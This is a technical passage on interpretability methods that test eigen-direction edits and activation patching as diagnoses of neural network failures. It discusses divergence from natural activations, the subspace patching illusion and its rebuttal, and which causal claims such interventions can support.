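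A change can also be harmless if it doesn't cross a threshold. If later layers respond only to whether a component is positive or negative, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs together with the activation's other values.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, or when it changes the network's behaviour in situations the experimenter didn't test. Their main example is a network with three neurons, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network assigns label A if the outputs add up to more than zero, and label B otherwise. To change the label of each B activation, the experimenter adds the average difference between the A and B activations to it.

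| Activation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit produces the correct label in both cases, but in case 1 it works only through neuron 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. An experimenter who checks only the label might therefore wrongly conclude that the edit reproduces how the network recognises A. Detecting this error requires inspecting the neurons.

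Grant and colleagues then move each edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations, and the network no longer labels it A. They take this to confirm that the original edit succeeded by leaving the natural region. But the nearest point is the exact average of the two A activations, and an average of natural activations can itself be unnatural, as the overall mean of Llama's PC1 also shows. The inactive third neuron is therefore better evidence for their explanation than the failed projection.

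An extension of the example shows how an edit can have side effects in only some contexts. The network gains a third label, C, and an extra input for context. After the edit to case 1, the network outputs the expected label A when this input is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the edit, the network does not output C for any value below 1. An experimenter who tests only values below 0.75 would miss this side effect.

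Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. In Llama, the damage from replacing PC1 with its overall mean is good evidence that the model needs roughly its usual PC1 values, but poor evidence that it uses text-specific information in PC1, because replacing PC1 with its mean at each position caused no damage.

### Training an intervention to stay closer to natural activations

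Distributed alignment search learns which directions to edit, so it can also learn to avoid unnatural results. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for this purpose. For each edited activation $\hat h$, they average natural activations from cases that already have the intended combination of values, which gives a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \frac12\lVert \hat h-h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2^2-\frac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert\hat h\rVert_2\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2}.$$

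The training loss is smallest when the edited activation matches the target in position and direction. Training changes only the learned directions, not the network's weights.

On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the intervention's accuracy. Grant and colleagues found a larger improvement on an artificial task with ten classes and two known causal dimensions. Training on a version of the penalty alone, instead of the correct output alone, reduced the earth mover's distance along the causal dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed about the same (99.7% and 99.88%).

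The penalty also helped the learned directions work on classes left out of their training. Across 30 training runs, those with greater divergence had lower accuracy on new classes, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. This doesn't establish that divergence caused the lower accuracy, because the runs also differed in their training losses and sets of classes, either of which could affect both divergence and accuracy.

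A test of PC1 can't use this method directly, because the covariance matrix fixes the direction and leaves nothing to train. But a researcher can still compute the target. If an edit should turn a failing activation into a passing one, the average of similar passing activations is a useful reference, provided that average is itself natural. The penalty also doesn't guarantee a sound result, since even a small divergence may activate a hidden pathway.

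### Why divergence alone does not invalidate a result

Grant and colleagues state that finding divergence from natural activations doesn't make a method invalid or its conclusions wrong. An intervention has to create a state that the input would not have produced, and changing one thing at a time often makes the activations differ somewhat from natural ones. Rejecting every result that involves such a difference would leave very few interventions.

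Plattner and colleagues replaced 20 directions in a failing run and obtained a normal sphere 100 times out of 100, while random edits of equal size never produced one. The edited activations mixed values from two runs, so they may well have been off-distribution. But the random edits were unnatural too, so it's hard to see how generic disruption alone would produce the correct shape every time.

This reasoning doesn't help when an edit causes a failure instead of repairing one. If replacing Llama's PC1 with its overall mean made the model hallucinate, the hallucinations could result from the same damage that raised its perplexity to 100. They would then provide little evidence about why the unedited model hallucinates.

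### Checks for an edited activation

The simplest check compares edited activations with natural ones from the same layer and token position, using a second set of natural activations as a baseline. In one measure, Grant and colleagues find the natural activations nearest to the edited one, compute the principal components of that neighbourhood, and measure how far the edited activation lies from the flat surface those components span. This works better than measuring distance from the average when natural activations lie on a curved surface.

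PC1 can dominate an ordinary distance measurement. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1. Similarly, an edit that preserves PC1 and scrambles everything else could appear close to a natural activation. Researchers should therefore measure the distance again without PC1, or divide the change along each direction by its normal spread. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses similar reasoning to design edits, weighting directions by how much natural activations vary along them.

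An edited activation's distance from natural activations does not show whether its unnatural part affects the output. Grant and colleagues propose isolating that part, adding it to a range of natural activations, and checking whether the output changes. If it doesn't, they classify the divergence as harmless. This test can identify some large changes as irrelevant, but it can miss effects that occur only in untested contexts or that depend on the edited activation itself. Recording which neurons become active only after the edit would help detect effects that depend on the edited activation, although neurons that are silent in a limited sample may still be active on other natural inputs.

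To keep edited activations closer to ones the network produces, a researcher can replace a component with its mean across inputs at the same position, or with its value from another input at that position (resampling). Resampling avoids averages that no input produces, but each draw adds noise, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 other prompts for each edit. Neither method ensures that the new value fits the rest of the activation. If a component is constant at a position, as at Llama's first token, replacing it with its mean changes nothing there and can't test whether the model needs the component.

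Changing which tokens are resampled can reverse a conclusion. Delisle and Tan ranked a sparse autoencoder's features by how much the loss rose after an edit, then checked whether the 50 most important features reappeared in another training run. In GPT-2, 4.0% reappeared when they resampled each feature's value at every token, compared with 83.0% when they resampled only where the feature was already active. Much of the apparent instability therefore depended on giving features new values at tokens where they were normally inactive.

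Some methods try to keep the whole activation natural instead of just one component. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to natural activations and moves along it rather than in a straight line. Whether the result is natural depends on how well the surface fits. Moving along the surface may also change several eigen-directions at once, which makes the method less suitable for testing one of them.

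An effect that remains when the edit is no larger than normal variation is more convincing than one that appears only at extreme strengths. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) applies this idea by rescaling the steering vector to the length of the difference between the activations for a correct prompt and a shuffled version of it, then checking whether steering still works. When testing a diagnosis of a failure, the equivalent limit on edit size would be the typical difference between activations in matched failing and passing runs.

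A small edit can still be unnatural if activations hardly vary along its direction. It can also fail to reveal a real cause. If a component causes failure only above a threshold, a partial reduction may leave it above that threshold. Later layers may also fully compensate for a small change but not a large one. A null result at low strength is therefore weaker evidence than a positive result.

**Performance on unaffected inputs.** Perplexity on ordinary text, the usual test for general damage, would have exposed the harm from Llama's overall mean, which raised perplexity more than sevenfold. But average loss can hide changes in particular abilities. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) notes that steering one behaviour may change many others, and tries to predict which ones will change and in which direction. Such predictions could help researchers choose what to test.

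A model can become more fragile even if its accuracy doesn't change. Fahradyan and colleagues measured the share of predictions that stayed the same after an attacker made small changes to the input. In the image model ViT Tiny, setting the four largest activations to zero reduced accuracy by about a sixth, from 71.88% to 59.38%, but nearly halved the share of stable predictions, from 39.84% to 21.88%. Testing slightly altered inputs as well as the originals would reveal some of this fragility, but no finite set of inputs can rule out a change that appears only in an untested context.

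## How the evidence compares with activation patching

Activation patching is a standard method in circuit analysis, which tries to identify the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. The experimenter replaces a component's value with one the network computed in another run, rather than with zero or an average. Researchers can patch a whole layer, a single attention head or one direction. Patching along an eigenvector therefore combines activation patching with eigenvector editing, but patching directions instead of whole units has a known weakness.

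### How patching works

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain the four steps of activation patching using a language model that completes sentences about landmarks.

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the property under study, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the first input and cache (store) the activation of one unit at one token.
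3. Run the model on the second input, replace the same unit's activation with the cached one, and let the later layers continue.
4. Compare the output with that of the unedited run.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched unit probably matters for recalling the location.

A patch often shifts the output without changing the answer, so researchers usually track the logit difference, the gap between the scores of the two candidate answers. Makelov and colleagues report the fraction of this gap that a patch removes. A value of 0% means no effect, and a value above 100% means the model now tends to score the other answer higher. They also report how often the patch changes which answer scores higher.

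In a study of failure, the experimenter can patch in either direction between a passing run and a failing one. Copying a value from the passing run into the failing run tests whether that value is enough to rescue it, while copying in the other direction tests whether the failing run's value is enough to cause the failure. Plattner and colleagues did both in their 3D reconstruction study and got different answers for the same cross-attention output, so a test in one direction can't replace a test in the other.

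### One formula for every edit

Let $c = v\cdot h$ be an activation's current component along a unit vector $v$, and let $c^*$ be the new one. Projecting out, mean replacement, amplification and patching along $v$ all have the form

$$h' = h + (c^* - c)\,v .$$

They differ only in the choice of $c^*$. In the earlier example, the component was 20 in one run and averaged 18 across runs, with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose a matching passing run has a component of 17.

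| New value $c^*$ | Example | Change in component | Change in standard deviations | Variance along $v$ if every run is edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −20 | 10 | 0 |
| Mean | 18 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Amplified, $\alpha = 3$ | 24 | +4 | 2 | 9 times as large |
| Another run's value | 17 | −3 | 1.5 | Unchanged, if runs exchange values |

For several directions, stored as the columns of $V$, patching becomes $h' = h + VV^\top(h_{\text{donor}} - h)$. If the columns of $V$ span the whole space, this replaces $h$ with $h_{\text{donor}}$, as in ordinary whole-state patching. Patching a single neuron is the case where $v$ is one of the original coordinate axes, as Grant and colleagues point out.

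A useful control, based on the last row of the table, is to shuffle the components along an eigen-direction among all the runs, so that each run receives another run's value. This keeps the same set of values and therefore the same variance along that direction. Components along different eigen-directions remain uncorrelated, apart from sampling error, so the whole spectrum is nearly unchanged. If the overall failure rate changes, the spectrum can't explain the change. If the rate stays the same but the failures move to the runs that received extreme values, the component determines which runs fail.

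Mean replacement and patching from random donors have the same average effect only if the output responds linearly to the component. For example, suppose a run fails whenever its component exceeds 21. Replacing the component with its mean of 18 prevents every failure, but patching from random donors does not, because some donors have values above 21.

### What each method can find

| | Setting an eigen-direction to zero, its mean or an amplified value | Activation patching |
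|---|---|---|
| Paired inputs | Not needed | Usually needed, with as few differences as possible |
| Realism of the new value | May never occur | Occurred in another run, but perhaps never with the rest of this activation |
| Locating a cause | Tests one layer at a time, along chosen directions | Can scan every layer, unit and token |
| Causes spread over several units | Covers them if they all write to the edited direction | Can miss them when units are patched one at a time |
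| Evidence about the spectrum | Tests leading directions and, with amplification, their variance | None, unless restricted to eigen-directions |

Good pairs are hard to find for many failures. Makelov and colleagues could swap the order of two names and leave every other word in place, so each token had an exact counterpart. A hallucinated answer can rarely be matched this way, because the passing answer usually differs in wording and length. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and concepts in language models, avoids the problem in one of its two parts by excluding every example the model gets wrong. It mentions explaining failures only as a possible extension, so strong results on that part don't show that a method can diagnose failures.

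Patching's main advantage is that it can search a network without a prior theory of where the cause lies. But an exact search needs a separate run for every connection, which takes too much compute in large models, and it measures each connection's effect alone. *MIB* scored circuits by how far their behaviour departed from the full model's, where 0 is best. On a task with names, exact patching scored 0.02 in GPT-2, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49, against 0.72 for random circuits and 0.02 for a gradient-based approximation that needs less compute. *MIB* used fewer examples for exact patching because it needs so much compute, which may explain part of this result. The other likely reason is that the effects of changing connections one at a time don't always predict what happens when several change together.

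Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give a clear example of a cause spread over several units in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They searched GPT-2 Small for the activity that encodes which of two names came first. Block 8 (counting from 0) contributed most, but a scan of single attention heads would have missed it, because a direction learned within any one of its heads produced the intended answer in 0% of cases. A direction in the combined output of all the heads did so in about 48% of cases, and one in the residual stream after the block in about 70%.

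An eigen-direction of the residual stream can capture such a cause because it combines the contributions of all earlier units at that token, but it is less useful for tracing where those contributions came from. Plattner and colleagues therefore patched whole units to find the site of the failure and then edited directions within that site.

### Patching principal components in prior-data fitted networks

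Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, also combined the two methods. A prior-data fitted network is a transformer trained on many synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset, called the context, it predicts values at further points in a single pass, without additional training. They investigated whether such networks represent how fast the data oscillate. "Spectral" in the title refers to frequencies in the data, not to eigenvalues. The experiments concern normal predictions rather than failures, but the design would work equally well for failures.

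The team began by patching the whole state. They gave a six-block network 50 pairs of sine waves whose frequencies differed by at least 1 Hz, and copied the state at every prediction point from a donor run $B$ into a run $A$. They measured the result by

$$\text{causal effect} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_{\text{patched}},\hat y_B)}{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_A,\hat y_B)},$$

where $\hat y$ is the prediction and MSE is the mean squared difference. The effect is 0 if the prediction doesn't move and 1 if it matches the donor's. The measure becomes unreliable when the two unedited predictions are already similar, because the denominator is then close to zero.

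Patching the state that enters any block from the second onward gave an effect of 0.999. Patching the state that enters the first block had no effect, because that state contains only the time points, which both runs share. The network therefore adds the frequency information in its first block. As expected, the control that replaced the encoded function values in the context, which amounts to swapping the data, gave an effect of 0.999, and the control that replaced the encoded time points gave 0.

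These patches show when the information enters the state but not which directions hold it. To find these directions, Sharma and colleagues computed the principal components of the states for 2,500 sine waves and ranked them by how strongly each correlated with frequency. They then patched the top $k$ components, the bottom $k$, or $k$ random directions. The table gives the causal effect in the same network, whose state has 128 dimensions.

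| Directions patched | Most related to frequency | Random | Least related to frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.026 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.592 | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 16 | 0.689 | 0.149 | 0.115 |
| 32 | 0.977 | 0.326 | 0.135 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

Patching only the component with the strongest correlation had almost no effect, but patching the next one as well raised the effect to 0.592. A researcher who tested only the top component would have concluded that it hardly mattered. Because the patches are cumulative, the table doesn't show whether the second component has an effect alone or only together with the first.

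The pattern was similar in TabPFN 2.5, a widely used tabular data network with a 192-dimensional state. Patching a few frequency-related components moved the prediction substantially, whereas patching random or unrelated directions had little effect until there were more than 100 of them. In five small networks trained only on data from decision trees, which contain no waves, the top 16 of 192 components had an average effect of 0.68 ± 0.23, compared with 0.06 ± 0.04 for 16 random directions.

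Real datasets have no single known frequency, so the team ranked TabPFN's components by variance alone, which makes this experiment closer to a test of leading eigenvectors. In seven of eight pairs of datasets, patching the top 64 components at block 12 of 24 transferred 85 to 95% of the effect of patching everything. In the eighth pair, which had 499 input features, it transferred 59%. Patching 64 random directions transferred 6 to 35%, and patching the 64 lowest-variance directions transferred at most 2%.

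This is strong evidence that the leading subspace carries most of the context's influence in TabPFN, but weaker evidence of why it does. On average, 64 random directions out of 192 hold only a third of the variance, so the comparison measures variance and sensitivity together, as in Salfati's formula.

The leading subspace is also large and unspecific. In every real pair, transferring half of the full effect took at least 24 directions, so PC1 alone would have transferred much less. In a control pair, the team shuffled the donor's target values so that they were unrelated to its inputs, and the top 64 directions still transferred 93% of the effect. A subspace that carries nearly all of the context's effect will also transfer most failures that the context causes. To support a specific diagnosis, a researcher would need a smaller set of directions that changes the failure without changing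 other predictions.

### Learned directions and causal abstraction

Sharma and colleagues ranked existing components. Cho and colleagues instead used distributed alignment search, which adjusts its directions by gradient descent until patching along them produces the outputs the researcher wants.

The desired outputs come from a theory called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task and proposes that certain directions in the network represent one of its variables. *MIB* gives the example of carrying the one in addition. In 17 + 25, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the first sum changes the simple model's answer to 32. If the proposed directions represent the carry, patching them from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should also make the network answer 32. The interchange intervention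 accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the patched network and the simple model give the same answer.

This standard is stricter than the usual test of a spectral diagnosis because it requires predicting the particular output for each pair, not just a change in the failure rate. Some diagnoses could meet it. For example, if PC1 encodes how many repetitions a text-to-speech model has left to say, patching PC1 from a run with two left into a run with four left should make the model say two more repetitions instead of four. The claim that the variance along PC1 is too large gives no such prediction by itself, so causal abstraction can't test it without further assumptions.

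*MIB* also includes principal components as candidates, using a learned mask to select which ones to patch. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported that methods with non-linear transformations substantially improved results in a later competition on the same benchmark. Some concepts may therefore lie along curves or surfaces, which no single eigenvector can capture.

### The subspace patching illusion

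Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output, so it can find one that changes the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. A patch along $v$ works only if the two runs differ along $v$ and changes along $v$ affect later layers. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can meet these two conditions by combining two unrelated parts, one that differs between the runs and one that affects later layers.

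Let $n$ be an inert direction, along which the runs differ but which has no effect on the output. Let $d$ be a dormant direction, which could affect the output but has nearly the same value in every run. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Combine them as $v = n\cos\theta + d\sin\theta$. The runs differ along $v$ only because they differ along $n$, so patching changes the dormant part by

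$$d\cdot(h'-h) = \sin\theta\,\cos\theta\;\, n\cdot(h_{\text{donor}}-h).$$

The inert difference moves the activation along the dormant direction. This movement is largest at 45 degrees, where it is half the difference along $n$.

A toy network from the paper, with one sign changed, illustrates this. It converts a number $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third coordinate carries the signal, the first is inert and the second is dormant. Patching along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$ changes the activation from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output from 1 to 5. The patch looks completely successful, although the third coordinate is still 1.

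The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears once. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find two directions that encode the order of the names, one in the hidden neurons of the feed-forward unit in block 8 and one in the residual stream after that block. They then removed the inert part of each direction and patched again.

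| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the feed-forward unit | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the feed-forward unit | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

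When Makelov and colleagues patched every hidden neuron in a feed-forward unit, the original answer became slightly stronger, yet patching one direction among those neurons removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when they removed the direction's inert part, which by definition can't itself affect the output. They also replaced the unit with one that had random weights and searched for a direction there. The search still succeeded, and the patch had an even larger effect. Researchers therefore can't use a direction found this way to infer what the original unit computed.

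Feed-forward units are especially prone to this problem. Each one in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations are inert. The residual stream is safer because all information at that token must pass through it to reach later blocks. The learned direction there kept most of its effect without its inert part, and the attention heads that wrote to it were the ones already known to send the name-order signal.

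*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) shows that comparing a direction's effect with that of the whole state is an unreliable check. In the toy network, the misleading direction passes because it has exactly the same effect as patching everything. In GPT-2 Small, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider sound has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). A sound direction can have a larger effect because the donor's other directions may push the output the opposite way. If one direction adds 5 to a logit and the rest subtract 4, patching everything adds only 1.

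### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues object to calling these results an illusion. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper.) They split the direction into its inert part $v_n$ and the remainder $v_r$. If $W$ is the matrix of output weights and $\Delta = h_{\text{donor}} - h$, the patch changes the unit's output by

$$W(h'-h) = (v_n\cdot\Delta + v_r\cdot\Delta)\,W v_r .$$

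Makelov and colleagues worried about the first term because it lets a difference in the inert part determine how far the relevant part moves. Wu and colleagues reply that this term will almost always be present, because inputs vary along whatever directions earlier layers produce, and nothing in training makes those directions perpendicular to the inert ones. They regard such cases as facts about how a network distributes information across its neurons.

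The main example is the third coordinate of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. Patching the direction $(0,0,1)$ from $x=5$ into $x=1$ gives an output of 5. The relevant part of that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with it gives only 1.8, or 20% of the intended change, so the test would reject the correct direction.

This example is weaker than it looks, because the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ has length 0.45 and the patching formula requires length 1. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the original code rescales the vector, and they say that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger. In this network, rescaling removes the discrepancy, because patching along $(0,2,1)/\sqrt5$ gives exactly 5. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ then passes too, because the output layer responds to only one direction and every relevant part points along it. The toy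 network therefore can't show whether the test works in a real unit with hundreds of output dimensions.

The objections to the GPT-2 results are more convincing. The learned direction in the feed-forward unit flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets about 91% of them right. Wu and colleagues found about 4% in their own replication and consider this a failure to find anything relevant. They also note that the logit difference can overstate a change. If the probability of one of two answers falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that one unit shouldn't be expected to flip many answers in a task that involves several attention heads, so a 46.7% reduction in the logit difference is considerable. This is a fair defence of the measure, but anyone who required a high interchange accuracy would still have rejected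 this direction as an explanation.

A second experiment on factual recall gave stronger effects. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along these directions often changed the fact the model recalled, but patching the whole feed-forward unit had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. Makelov and colleagues say the problem is probably worst when a method overfits to a small dataset. Both points are reasons to test a direction on new inputs.

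### How far the illusion threatens a high-variance direction

The misleading patch requires a direction $d$ that affects the output but hardly varies between runs. An eigen-direction can contain very little of such a direction. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix $C$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let $s_d$ be the standard deviation of the activations along $d$. Since variance along $d$ is a weighted sum over all the eigen-directions $v_i$,

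$$s_d^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(d\cdot v_i)^2 \;\ge\; \lambda\,(d\cdot v)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |d\cdot v| \le \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{\lambda}} .$$

If an edit moves the component along $v$ by $z$ of its standard deviations, it moves the activation along any other direction by at most $z$ of that direction's standard deviations. Replacing a component of 20 with a patched value of 17 moves it by 1.5 standard deviations, so the activation moves along a dormant direction $d$ by at most 1.5 of that direction's standard deviations. Projecting the component out moves it by 10 standard deviations, which allows a much less natural change along $d$. A direction with no variance is perpendicular to every eigenvector with nonzero variance.

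In the toy network, PC1 is $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. Patching along it from $x=5$ into $x=1$ gives $(5,0,5)$, exactly the activation the network produces for $x=5$. The misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ is not one of the eigenvectors with nonzero variance, and patching along it changes the dormant coordinate by 2, even though that coordinate is constant across inputs.

However, PC1 can mix causal and inert parts. In the toy network, the inert first coordinate supplies half of the leading eigenvalue, so deleting that coordinate would halve the eigenvalue without changing any output. In a real network, the inert part could supply nearly all the variance that makes a direction PC1. Patching PC1 would still succeed through the small causal part. The patch would correctly show that something along PC1 affects the failure, but a diagnosis that blamed the large eigenvalue would be wrong.

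A researcher can test whether a leading eigenvector's large variance is incidental by splitting the eigenvector into an inert part and the rest, then editing each separately. The variance is incidental if editing the inert part has no effect and editing the rest reproduces the full effect. The split is easiest inside a feed-forward unit, where the inert directions are exactly those that the output weights map to zero. The residual stream probably has few directions that are inert for every later unit, because many units receive it. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the query weights of three attention heads in place of the output weights, which covers only part of what later layers compute.

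The protection also applies only to the activations used to compute the covariance matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, activations after the first token hardly vary along the PC1 that Delisle and Tan edited. A change that is small relative to the overall standard deviation can therefore be very large relative to the variation at later tokens, and patching a first-token value into a later position could activate a pathway that never operates there. Computing a separate covariance matrix for each position would avoid this problem. The bound also considers each direction on its own, so it doesn't rule out the unnatural combinations of components that Grant and colleagues describe.

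How the researcher selects the direction also matters. Sharma and colleagues argue that ordering components by variance guards against the illusion because it uses no labels, so the researcher can't choose directions to fit the outcome. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) makes a similar argument for subspaces chosen to depend on each other as little as possible, but eigen-directions meet only the weaker condition of being uncorrelated. The protection is also weaker if the researcher tries many layers and eigenvectors and reports only the most effective edit.

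### Which claims an intervention supports

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about networks into three levels taken from Judea Pearl's work on causation. Claims at the first level are about association, meaning that two things occur together, such as high variance along PC1 and hallucination. Claims at the second are about what happens on average when an experimenter intervenes to change something. Claims at the third are counterfactual, about what would have happened in one particular run if something had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at a higher one.

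Patching and eigen-direction edits both provide evidence about the effects of interventions. If replacing PC1 with its mean lowers the failure rate from 40% to 10%, the result supports the claim that this edit reduces this failure in this model on prompts like those tested. Joshi and colleagues argue that such a result doesn't show that the edited part is the only mechanism, because other parts could produce the same behaviour. Successful steering also doesn't show that the model represents a concept along the steering direction, because the direction may mix several concepts or change the output by a route the model doesn't normally use.

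They also warn against concluding from a single principal component that a concept has only one dimension. The concept may occupy a larger subspace, and different datasets may then yield different directions within it. In Sharma and colleagues' six-block network, for example, patching the top frequency-related component had almost no effect until the team patched a second one with it.

Overstatement appears to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They classified the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely. They attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

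Their position on necessity seems too strict for a network with fixed weights. They hold that interventions can't establish the counterfactual "without this component, this run would have come out differently". But an experimenter can run the same input with and without an edit, holding everything else constant, which medical researchers can't do with a patient. The word "without" is still ambiguous, because a component of 20 could become 0, 18 or 17, and the run might fail with one of these values and pass with another. A claim that PC1 is necessary for a failure therefore needs to specify the replacement value.
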